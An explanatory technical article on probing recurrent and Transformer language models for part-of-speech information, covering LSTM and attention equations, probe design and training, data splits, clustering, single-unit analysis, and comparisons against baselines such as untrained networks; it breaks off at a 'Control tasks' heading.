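# Probing recurrent networks for linguistic information and comparing hidden-state statistics with attention weights

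## Recurrent networks, attention and the question of what they encode

A recurrent neural network processes text one word at a time. After each word it outputs a vector, called the hidden state, and takes that vector back in along with the next word, so the hidden state works as a summary of the text so far. In the mid-2010s these networks dominated machine translation, sentiment analysis and many other language tasks.

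A recurrent network's hidden state consists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers for each word. These numbers are learned in training rather than designed, so they come without labels. Researchers have wanted to know what they encode, for instance whether a word's vector contains its grammatical class and, if so, whether the network uses that information. Many recurrent networks also have an attention layer, which divides a total weight of 1 among the words in the text. Whether the words with large weights are the ones that mattered, as people often assume, depends a good deal on what the layer computes the weights from.

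### From a word to a hidden state

Take "Janet will back the bill", an example sentence from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs* (2026). The network first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the word turns up. Write x_t for the embedding of word t and h_t for the hidden state after it. The simplest recurrent design then computes

```
h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)
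```

where W and U are matrices of trained weights and g is a function such as tanh, which squashes each coordinate into a fixed range. One coordinate of h_t is a unit. The starting state h_0 is all zeros, so h_1 depends on "Janet" and nothing else. At "will" the network mixes h_1 with the new embedding to get h_2. At "back" it does the same with h_2, and here the design starts to pay off. The embedding of "back" is identical in "my back hurts", but the state before it is different, so h_3 is different too. U and W stay the same at every step.

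In principle, h_5 can still hold a trace of "Janet", but Jurafsky and Martin explain that in practice hidden states in this simple design mostly reflect the last few words. One reason is that a single vector has to serve the current prediction and also carry information forward for later ones. Another is that training sends an error signal backwards through the steps and multiplies it at each one, which often shrinks it to zero. They illustrate the problem with "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with "flights" despite the singular "airline" in between.

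The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and three gates that control what enters and leaves it:

```
f_t = σ(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)         forget gate
i_t = σ(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t)         input gate
o_t = σ(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)         output gate
g_t = tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t)      new material
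c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t        cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                  hidden state
```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so a gate near 0 erases a value and a gate near 1 lets it through. (Software libraries usually also add a constant inside each bracket.) The forget gate scales down the old cell state, the input gate sets how much new material is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in h_t.

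Two properties of these equations matter when computing statistics from an LSTM. First, every unit of h_t lies between −1 and 1, while the cell state has no such limit. Second, the cell can hold information that the output gate keeps out of h_t, so a test that uses only hidden states can miss what the network is storing for later. Jurafsky and Martin call c_t the "context" vector, which can be confusing because work on attention uses that name for something else.

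A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs a second LSTM over the same text from right to left and concatenates the two hidden states for each word. In "Janet will back the bill", half of the vector for "back" depends on "Janet will back" and the other half on "back the bill".

### Attention

In early neural translation systems, an encoder network processed the source sentence and passed its final hidden state to a decoder network, which wrote the translation. That single vector had to hold all the information the decoder received about the source. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave the decoder access to all the encoder's hidden states, with a weight on each. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from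 17.82 to 26.75.

An attention layer gives each hidden state h_j a score, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the hidden states in those proportions:

```
additive score      e_j = vᵀ tanh(W₁ h_j + W₂ q)
dot-product score   e_j = h_j · q
softmax             α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)
context vector      Σ_j α_j h_j
```

The layer compares each hidden state with the vector q, called the query; v, W₁ and W₂ are trained parameters. A common variant divides the dot product by the square root of the number of units. The softmax makes every attention weight positive and the weights sum to 1. If the five words of the Janet sentence get scores of 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1, their weights are about 0.18, 0.07, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.18, so the hidden state for "back" gets about half of the total weight in the context vector.

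The source of the query depends on the task. In Bahdanau's translator, it is the decoder's latest state, so the weights change with every word of the translation. When the input is a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question, *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) takes the last hidden state of one text as the query for the other. A classifier with a single text has no natural query. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) trains one fixed query vector for all inputs, and *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* leaves the query out.

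In both of these single-text designs, a word's score after training depends on the text only through that word's hidden state. The softmax then normalizes the score against those of the other hidden states. The attention weights are therefore a function of the hidden states and can't serve as an independent check on them. Correlating the variance of h_j with α_j, for example, compares two numbers that both depend on h_j.

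When attention uses a dot-product score, some association between hidden-state statistics and attention weights is to be expected, regardless of which words are important. The score h_j · q equals the length of h_j times the length of q times the cosine of the angle between them, so lengthening a hidden state that points towards the query raises its weight, whatever the word means.

Not all attention mechanisms compute their weights by comparing decoder and encoder states. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) tried three scores that do, but also a "location" version that computes the weights from the decoder's state alone. In that version, the encoder's hidden states are used only in the weighted sum.

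### Parts of speech and the networks people study

Researchers most often look in hidden states for part of speech, one of the oldest properties in linguistics. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) recounts that a Greek grammar of about 100 BC, traditionally attributed to Dionysius Thrax, listed eight parts of speech: noun, verb, pronoun, preposition, adverb, conjunction, participle and article. A modern equivalent is the tag set of Universal Dependencies, a community project to annotate grammar in the same way across languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) reports annotated collections for 90 languages. The set has 17 tags, which *Counting trees* (2025) lists with their meanings, including separate tags for proper nouns, auxiliary verbs, punctuation and a leftover class, X. English corpora often use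 a finer set that also marks distinctions such as verb tense.

| | Janet | will | back | the | bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies | PROPN | AUX | VERB | DET | NOUN |
| Finer English tags | NNP | MD | VB | DT | NN |

Three of these five words could have a different tag in another sentence. "Will" and "back" can be nouns, as in a legal will or a person's back, and "bill" can be a verb, as in billing a customer. Because a word's part of speech depends on its sentence, a network that represents it has to combine the word with its context, which it does in the hidden state.

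Most of the networks under study perform one of three tasks. A language model predicts the next word after every word by applying another matrix and a softmax to h_t. Grammatical class helps with this prediction, since a verb is far more likely than a determiner after "Janet will". A basic language model has no attention layer. A translation model has an encoder and a decoder, and usually computes a new set of attention weights for each word it outputs.

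A text classifier gives one answer for the whole text, such as whether a film review is positive. It can compute that answer from the last hidden state, the average of all hidden states, or a context vector. With attention, it has a single set of weights per text, which makes it the easiest model for comparing each word's weight with a hidden-state statistic. But its training signal comes only from the final answer. A classifier can learn to sort film reviews well without separating nouns from verbs, so a null result from a classifier is weak evidence about language models.

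### Elman's clusters

The search for grammar in hidden states goes back to Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs and joined them into a stream of 27,354 words. The input vector for each word had a 1 in that word's own position and zeros elsewhere, so the input did not indicate that "dog" was more like "cat" than like "smash". Over six passes through the stream, a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word.

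Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through again and saved the hidden state at every word. He averaged the hidden states for each word to get 29 vectors, and a clustering program arranged these in a tree by similarity. Although the network had been given no grammatical labels, the tree had one large branch of verbs and another of nouns. The verbs were divided by whether they take an object. The nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, with humans separated from animals and food from breakable things.

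A footnote records Tony Plate's objection that averaging hidden states over many occurrences of each word might produce the word classes even in a network that had learned nothing. Hidden states depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same sorts of words. Elman responded by clustering all the occurrences individually, and found the same tree, with no occurrence of any word on another word's branch. This addresses the averaging, but I think it only half answers the objection, since an untrained network also receives a different input for each word and would tend to keep the words apart. Clustering the states of an untrained network would have answered it directly, but the paper doesn't do this.

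In another test, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word absent from the training data, and ran them through the network without further training. The averaged vector for "zog" occupied the same position in the tree as "man" had. Training had not adjusted the input weights for "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it.

The evidence from real English is more mixed. Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, trained an LSTM to predict *War and Peace* letter by letter and clustered its hidden states at the spaces between words. One cluster contained 89.9 percent of the modal verbs ("will", "could", "might"). Another contained only past-tense verbs, but just 4.5 percent of those in the text. About 71 percent of all the clusters contained only one or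 two different words or reflected punctuation. Such states therefore encode word class along with spelling, word identity and much else, and clustering shows whichever of these dominates.

Transformers, which handle long-distance dependencies well and can train on all the words of a text in parallel, have since almost entirely replaced LSTMs in language processing. Recurrence has made a partial comeback, however. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, describe two newer recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, that also train in parallel and perform about as well as Transformers of equal size. Most of the analysis tools they tried, including simple probes, also worked on these models. The states of these models are more complicated than h_t, though. Version 5 of RWKV keeps a set of matrices, and each Mamba block keeps two separate states.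 Researchers still use LSTMs to study attention, partly because they have one attention layer to examine. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses recurrent encoders because early trials gave little hope of finding a single Transformer layer or head whose weights made a plausible explanation.

### Encoded, used, important

Elman's tree supports a claim about what the hidden states contain. Claims about how the network works and about which words drive its output each need their own evidence, although it is easy to move from one claim to the next without it.

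Information is *encoded* in a hidden state if someone can predict it from that state. The usual test now is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as part of speech, from the states of a frozen network. If the probe succeeds, the information is available to it, but the network's later layers may not use that information.

A network *uses* information if removing or altering that information changes its output. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, illustrate the difference between encoding information and using it with a translation experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues. A classifier could recover tense from the encoder's sentence vectors about 90 percent of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79 percent of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues inferred that some of the information is lost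 in decoding. That inference is reasonable, but the figures don't establish that the decoder relied on the same information in the sentences it got right. Testing that would require altering the vectors and checking how the translations change.

*Importance* applies to words, whereas the other two claims concern properties such as tense. A word is important to the extent that removing or altering it or its hidden state changes the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measure importance by deleting one word at a time and rerunning the network. If a classifier gives a review a 90 percent chance of being positive, but only 60 percent after a word is deleted, that word scores 0.3.

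In a classifier that sorts sentences into politics and sport, a probe might always be able to tell from h_4 that "the" is a determiner, even though the classifier doesn't use this fact and gives the same answer when "the" is removed. Deleting "bill" might change the answer, even though the classifier doesn't use the fact that "bill" is a noun.

Deleting a word also differs from deleting its hidden state. In a BiLSTM, removing "bill" from the sentence changes the hidden states of all the other words, whereas blanking out h_5 leaves traces of "bill" in the other four. An attention weight applies to the hidden state. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the weight "reflects the importance" of the encoder's vector at that position. Later readers applied this idea to the word itself, and Jain and Wallace dispute that attention weights reliably show what drove a prediction.

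## Training a probe to predict part of speech

To probe for part of speech, researchers run text with known tags through a trained network, save one vector per word, and train the probe to predict each word's tag from its vector. Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to do each step, and some of these choices change the probe's accuracy by several percentage points.

### Collecting the vectors

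The network's weights must stay frozen while the probe trains. Otherwise the probe's errors would also change the network, and the final accuracy would measure a network that had learned to tag. Dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, must also be off, or the same sentence will produce different states on each run.

The tags can come from human annotators or from an automatic tagger. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) used both to probe LSTM translators trained on TED talks. For one Arabic-to-English encoder, the probe scored 80.3 percent on hand-tagged text and 89.6 percent on automatically tagged text. The automatic tags covered the talks, while the hand-tagged text came from a separate, smaller corpus, so tag quality is only one possible reason for the gap.

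Automatic taggers also make systematic mistakes. When Hiebert and colleagues compared their *War and Peace* clusters with a tagger's output, the cluster of modal verbs seemed to be only 59 percent modals. The tagger had apparently labelled words like "don't" and "can't" as nouns, and correcting this raises the figure to about 80 percent.

If the network takes whole words as input, each word has one state per layer. Many networks instead split rare words into pieces. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) found that the state at a word's last piece consistently gave better results than the average over its pieces. This makes sense for a network that reads left to right, because it hasn't read the whole word until the last piece. The right-to-left half of a BiLSTM finishes the word at its first piece, so it is reasonable to take that half of the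 vector from the first piece's state.

Networks that read characters or bytes need a different rule for matching hidden states to tags. Hiebert and colleagues used the state at the space after each word, which left out the roughly 16 percent of words followed by something other than a space, such as punctuation. In a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Carvalho gave every byte the tag of the word containing it and added a separate tag for spaces. This keeps all the text, but long words count more than short ones in the accuracy, and the probe often has to predict a tag before the network has read the whole word. At the first byte of "back", for example, the network has read only the "b".

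### Which state and which tag

The hidden state is the natural vector to probe, because the network's later layers receive it directly as input. The cell state is also worth probing, since it can hold information that the output gate keeps out of the hidden state. Carvalho used cell states for this kind of test. Cell states have no fixed range, so rescaling each unit to the same variance before training helps, particularly if the probe penalizes large weights.

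Gates are harder to interpret. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, point out that a gate affects the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function, so a probe for gates may need to be nonlinear as well. But such a probe could compute properties of the input that the network itself never extracts.

The probe usually predicts the tag of the word the network has just read. In a left-to-right network, the words read so far don't always determine this tag. In "I know that", the word "that" could be a pronoun, a determiner ("that man") or a conjunction ("that he left"), depending on what follows. An error in such a case isn't evidence that the representation is poor. A BiLSTM also reads the words that follow, so a probe trained on its states can do better.

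For a language model, it is equally sensible to train the probe to predict the next word's tag, because word class helps with predicting the next word. Accuracy will be lower, because the text so far rarely determines what comes next. Predicting the previous word's tag tests whether the hidden state retains information about earlier input. Both tests have a different meaning in a BiLSTM, because half of the vector comes from a backward network that has already read the next word but not the previous one.

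It is easy to misalign hidden states and part-of-speech tags by one word. Language-modelling code often stores each state alongside the next word, which the state is used to predict. Anyone who attaches the tags to those stored words will accidentally train the probe to predict the next word's part of speech, and may conclude that the network encodes little grammatical information.

### Splitting the data

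The probe needs separate training, development and test sets. The development set is for choosing the layer, the regularization penalty and when to stop training, and the test set is for the final result. Each sentence should be entirely in one set, because neighbouring hidden states are similar, especially those at bytes of the same word. A random split over positions would put near-copies of the training vectors in the test set.

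Splitting the data by sentence still leaves most words in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn to tag vectors like those for "the" as determiners, even if the hidden states encode only the word's identity. Holding out word types prevents this by putting every occurrence of a word such as "bill" in the same set. This works for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which have thousands of members, but English has so few determiners that holding some out leaves the probe very little to learn from.

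Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 experiments suggest that part-of-speech accuracy depends heavily on how familiar the words are. The team compared an Arabic encoder that learned a vector for each word with one that built word vectors from characters. Building vectors from characters raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from the training data. The two encoders were much closer on common words.

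A stricter design uses only words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and trains the probe to separate the noun uses from the verb uses of each word. The probe then can't tell the uses apart by identifying the word. However, the sample is small and unusual, since most words strongly favour one tag.

### Training the classifier and reporting its accuracy

The standard probe is a softmax classifier, also called multinomial logistic regression. For each tag k it learns a weight vector w_k, with one weight per unit, and a constant b_k:

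```
score of tag k         s_k = w_k · h_t + b_k
probability of tag k   p_t(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m)
loss                   L = −(1/N) Σ_t log p_t(y_t)
```

Here y_t is the correct tag of word t and N is the number of words in the training set. A word adds 0.22 to the sum if the probe gives its correct tag a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. Carvalho instead trained one yes-or-no classifier per tag and chose the tag whose classifier gave the highest score. He also added an L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero and makes it easier to see which units the probe relies on.

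A multilayer probe has a hidden layer between the network's hidden state and the tag scores. For a 500-unit state and 34 tags, a linear probe has about 17,000 parameters, and a probe with a hidden layer of 500 units has about 268,000. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear probe because it should read information out of the state and leave the complex computation to the network. Belinkov and colleagues argued in 2017 that a good representation should let a nonlinear classifier extract useful information. Their linear probes scored lower but showed similar trends, and Belinkov and Glass report the same pattern from other studies. The choice of probe therefore matters little for ranking layers or networks, but it matters a lot for claims about how much a state encodes. A linear probe is the better default, and running both is worthwhile.

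Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 settings are a workable starting point for a multilayer probe. The probe has 500 hidden units with ReLU activation and dropout of 0.5. It is trained using the Adam optimiser with default settings and batches of 16, and training stops when the development loss has not improved for five epochs.

Overall accuracy depends mostly on common tags, so each tag needs its own scores. Recall for verbs is the share of true verbs that the probe labels as verbs. Precision is the share of its verb labels that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall. Macro F1 averages F1 over the tags with equal weight, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one.

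A confusion matrix, which compares true tags with predicted ones, shows what kind of information is missing. In the 2017 Arabic experiments, probes on the word-based encoder often mistook nouns with a definite article for nouns without one, while probes on the character-based encoder rarely did. Arabic writes the article as a prefix, "Al-", which a character-based network can detect even in words absent from its training data.

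### Testing rival hypotheses with a probe

Hupkes and colleagues introduced the term "diagnostic classifier" for a more ambitious use of probes, to find out how a network solves a problem. Their networks read bracketed sums such as "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))", one symbol at a time, and learned to output the answer. They analysed one with only 15 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but have two gates and no cell state.

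They considered two ways of doing the sum. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. A cumulative solver keeps a running total and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. The two require different intermediate values. After the "3" in the example, the recursive solver holds −1, the value of the current bracket, while the cumulative solver holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

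Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the cumulative and recursive values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. On expressions of the same length, another probe predicted with 93 percent accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting.

They concluded that the network follows something close to the cumulative strategy. The comparison is persuasive because both probes were linear and used the same states, so a more powerful probe can't explain the better fit. The match was still imperfect. The predicted values changed gradually where the true ones jumped, and the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, although those should be easy to process with the cumulative strategy.

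Researchers can make a similar comparison for part of speech by training one probe to predict each word's tag in its sentence and another to predict the word's most frequent tag in the corpus. If the second probe does much better on ambiguous words, the states mostly encode the word's identity.

### Part of speech across the layers of a translator

A network with several recurrent layers has a hidden state for each word at every layer, and the probe has to use one of them. Belinkov and colleagues found in 2017 that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer of a two-layer encoder than from the second in every language they tried, but that adding the second layer improved translation. They suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent meaning.

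The follow-up was larger. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, trained four-layer LSTM encoders on two million sentences of United Nations text, with English as the source and five different target languages. They then probed the encoders on the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged corpus, using 908,000 words for training and 54,000 for testing. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows, where layer 0 is the word embedding:

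| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Bidirectional | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The clearest result is the four-point gain from layer 0 to layer 1, which must come from context because a word's embedding is the same in every sentence. Reading in both directions adds about one more point. The recurrent layers differ very little, and their order depends on the target language. Accuracy peaked at layer 1 for Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but at layer 4 for French and Spanish. The advantage of lower layers is too small and irregular here to justify probing only one layer, so it is better to probe them all and report the accuracy of each.

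The absolute accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a rule that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.95 percent on the same test, about the same as the left-to-right encoder. An LSTM system that Belinkov and colleagues trained directly on tagging reached 95.55 percent, only 3.6 points above that rule on English newspaper text.

They also probed for semantic tags, which separate, for example, the reflexive "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" from the emphatic one in "Sarah herself bought a book". The most-frequent-tag rule scored 82.0 percent on these tags, and the probe on the left-to-right encoder's top layer scored 88.2 percent. The states clearly encoded context, and predicting part of speech was a weak test of this. Reporting accuracy on ambiguous words separately would make the part-of-speech test stronger.

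Part-of-speech accuracy also depends on the network's training task. One encoder in the 2018 study learned to reproduce its English input instead of translating it. It did so almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, but a probe on its top layer predicted part of speech with only 86.9 percent accuracy, lower than a probe on the embeddings. To copy a sentence, the network must track which words occurred but has little need to group them into classes.

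Removing the attention layer also lowered probe accuracy in the 2017 study. Accuracy fell from 89.6 to 74.1 percent for the encoder of an Arabic-to-English translator, but only from 86.7 to 85.5 percent for the decoder of an English-to-Arabic one. This may be because attention lets the decoder draw on every encoder state, so training favors states that describe the word at their own position. But the translator without attention was also much worse overall, which could account for part of the drop. Its BLEU score was 11.9, compared with 24.7 with attention.

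### When part of speech appears in training

A probe on a fully trained network doesn't show when the network learned to separate nouns from verbs. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer LSTM language model through training. They compared its states with those of other networks trained to predict part of speech, semantic tags or the topic of the text, instead of probing the model.

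SVCCA first reduces each network's states to the main directions in which they vary. It then finds directions in the two networks that correlate over the same words, and averages those correlations. A high average means that the two sets of states are similar up to a linear transformation.

The language model learned part of speech early, while information about topic continued to build up later in training. Its recurrent layers became more similar to the tagger's, and its embedding layer less so. In *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, Saphra (2021) argues that part of speech comes first because it depends on a few nearby words, while topic depends on the whole document, and LSTMs learn short sequences before building longer ones out of them.

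Similarity between a language model's hidden states and a tagger's is weaker evidence that the model encodes part of speech than a probe's accuracy is. The tagger's states also encode word identity and other information that helps with tagging, and the language model's states could come to resemble them for that reason. Even so, a probe on a half-trained network may detect part of speech fully in place while the network still has much else to learn, so comparisons between networks should state how long each one trained.

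### Clusters and single units

Some methods test for part of speech without training a classifier on the whole state. Clustering uses no labels until the end, so it can't learn the tags from them. Hiebert and colleagues clustered the hidden states of the top layer of a three-layer LSTM, with 512 units per layer, over the first 250,000 characters of the novel. They found 70 clusters using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of clusters and may leave outliers unassigned.

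Besides the clusters of modals and past-tense verbs, there was a cluster that contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" in "it's" and "that's". Both are spelled the same, so the distinction must come from context. Clustering the output gates gave 77 clusters that followed spelling more closely. For example, "would", "could" and "should" were in one cluster and "don't", "won't" and "can't" were in another.

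Hiebert and colleagues also computed a vector for each word by averaging the states after it. "Deck" occurs once in the novel, as a verb, and its five nearest neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". They argue that the network inferred the word class from that one context, since nothing in the spelling of "deck" marks it as a verb. But all five neighbours begin with "d", so spelling also shaped the vector.

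Clustering mostly reflects the largest differences between hidden states, so it can miss a small but consistent difference that a probe would detect. Failure to find a noun cluster is therefore weak evidence that the states don't encode whether a word is a noun.

Single-unit analysis checks whether one coordinate is enough. The Freiburg project followed a finding by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who had discovered a unit in a byte-level LSTM that tracked whether a product review was positive. Carvalho trained a similar network with 2,048 units on Wikipedia articles and probed its cell state for part of speech. He then picked the one, two or three units with the largest weights for each tag and trained new classifiers on those alone. With related tags merged, the overall accuracies on a small Wikipedia sample were:

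| Units per tag | All | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 87.3 | 52.6 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

Some tags had a prominent unit, such as unit 1961, which was usually negative at the bytes of base-form verbs like "back" in "will back". No unit stood out for adverbs. No single unit identified spaces well either, but three units together did so with 97.8 percent accuracy. Most of the information about part of speech was therefore spread over many units.

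The method can overstate or understate the role of a unit. If ten units carry the same signal, an L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other nine, so a large weight doesn't mean that only that unit carries the signal. The three units with the largest weights also aren't necessarily the three that work best together. Training time may matter too, since Saphra's thesis found that word representations in LSTMs concentrate on a few units late in training. *Character Eyes* used individual units to compare how difficult different languages are for part-of-speech taggers built on character-level LSTMs. Those networks learned tagging from labelled data, so their units don't show what a language model learns by itself.

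### Part of speech in Transformer language models

Two studies from 2026 return to these questions in Transformers. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a much longer vector whose entries are nearly all zero. Each entry, called a feature, is meant to have one clear meaning. The autoencoder turned the 4,096 units of a late layer of LLaMA-3-8B into 131,072 features.

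Linear probes on these features predicted the 17 Universal Dependencies tags with 88 percent accuracy, against 92 percent for the original layer. Macro F1 on the features was only 0.78 because the probes did worse on rare tags. A control probe trained on random tags, one assigned to each word type, reached 54 percent, so memorising words explains only part of the accuracy.

No tag had its own dedicated feature. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues found the smallest group of high-weight features that covered 95 percent of the tag's words, counting a word as covered if at least one feature in the group was active on it. Together, the groups contained 498 features, which gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. Closed classes such as determiners needed fewer features than nouns or verbs, mainly because they have fewer word forms, according to the researchers. The groups also overlapped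 considerably. For example, features for verbs tended to respond to nouns with the same spelling, as in "to drink" and "the drink".

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's state is due to its class. They took 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, averaged the states for each use, and split each average into four parts:

```
average for word i in class c = overall mean + word part(i) + class part(c) + interaction(i, c)
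```

The word part is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" share. The class part is what all the verb uses share. The interaction is whatever remains, such as something particular to "walk" as a verb. In the final layers of six Transformers, the word part made up 66 to 85 percent of the structure, the interaction 10 to 25 percent and the class part 4 to 8 percent. These shares exclude the variation between sentences, which was larger than all three parts combined.

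Houghton and colleagues then removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs across words, and probed each word separately for whether it was used as a noun or a verb. Accuracy was still 90 and 94 percent in the largest models of the two families, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The states therefore encode part of speech partly in a way shared across words and partly in ways specific to each word. A probe with high accuracy may be using either, which is a good reason to test it on word types left out of training.

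Much of this agrees with the older work on recurrent networks. Linear probes recover part of speech from both kinds of network, and in both the information is spread over groups of units or features that rarely match a single tag. The large share for word identity also fits Hiebert and colleagues' clusters, most of which corresponded to one or two words or to punctuation. If LSTM states have similar proportions, a statistic of the whole state, such as its variance, will depend far more on the particular word and sentence than on part of speech.

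The exact proportions and the findings about layers are less likely to transfer to LSTMs, so they have to be measured there directly. Houghton and colleagues found that the class part and the interaction both grew with depth, while the LSTM translators gained almost nothing after their first recurrent layer. A recurrent layer can already combine a word with everything before it, and the two sets of networks also differ in size, training task and method of measurement.

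## Checking a probe's accuracy against baselines

Most English words have the same part of speech nearly every time they occur, so a probe can score well just by recognising the word. An accuracy of 97 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well simpler methods do and how well the same probe does on vectors or labels that contain less grammatical information.

### A worked example

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman trained one LSTM language model to read left to right and another to read right to left, on 63 million English sentences, and joined the two hidden states for each word. A probe with one hidden layer then used the LSTMs' first-layer states to predict which of the 45 Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags each word had, with 96.7 percent accuracy.

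The easiest baseline is to give every word the most common tag. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) reports that this is right 12.6 percent of the time on OntoNotes, a corpus with a similar tag set. Any working probe beats that. This majority baseline matters more for yes-or-no questions. If a quarter of the words are nouns, always answering "not a noun" gives 75 percent accuracy.

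Giving each word its most frequent tag is a harder baseline to beat. In "Janet will back the bill", this rule would probably tag four of the five words correctly and get "back" wrong, because "back" is more often an adverb. The rule scored 89.9 percent on Zhang and Bowman's data.

A probe on the language model's word embeddings was slightly more accurate, at 90.6 percent. This probe can't separate the different uses of "back" either, because a word has the same embedding in every context. Its main advantage is on words that are rare or missing in the probe's training data, since trained embeddings place similar words close together.

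The last baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A probe on its first layer was 93.7 percent accurate, 3.8 points better than the most-frequent-tag rule. The trained network reached 96.7 percent, 6.8 points better than the rule, so training accounts for 3.0 of those points. This is still a sizeable effect, since it cuts the error rate from 6.3 to 3.3 percent, but it is much smaller than a reader might assume from the 96.7 percent accuracy alone.

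### Why untrained networks score so well

An LSTM with random weights still mixes each word with the words around it. Its state for "back" after "will" differs consistently from its state for "back" after "my". With enough examples, a probe can learn which mixtures go with which tags, although nothing in the network reflects grammar. In reservoir computing, engineers have long used fixed random networks like this and trained only the output layer.

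If this explanation is right, probes on untrained networks should need a lot of training data. Zhang and Bowman checked by training probes on 10 percent and 1 percent of the sentences. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Trained embedding | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
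| Trained LSTM, layer 1 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |

The gap between the trained and untrained LSTMs grows from 3.0 to 20.3 points. With only about 400 sentences, the probe on the untrained network does worse than a rule that ignores context.

Zhang and Bowman also trained classifiers to predict, from one hidden state, the word a fixed number of positions away. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one at this. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks do well at tagging because they represent grammar, not because the probe recovers the neighbouring words and memorises their tags. The experiment with less data is better evidence for this, because a trained state still contains some information about neighbouring words and the word test can't rule out that the probe uses it.

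The amount of probe data can reverse a ranking. Zhang and Bowman trained other LSTMs to reproduce their input sentence. With all the probe data, none of these copying networks beat the untrained network on part of speech. With 1 percent of the data, the copying networks' best layers scored between 79 and 82 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for the untrained network. The full-data result alone might suggest that learning to copy destroys grammatical information.

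An untrained network also helps check claims about layers. The previous section described translation encoders whose first layer predicted part of speech better than their second. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer also did better in untrained networks, by about three points, so the difference may come from stacking LSTM layers and have little to do with what the network learned.

A baseline can randomise all or part of the network. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the embeddings, which measures the effect of training as a whole. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them isolates what the recurrent layers learned. This second baseline is harder to beat, and it is the right one for a claim about hidden states. Both baselines are worth running with several random initialisations.

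### Control tasks

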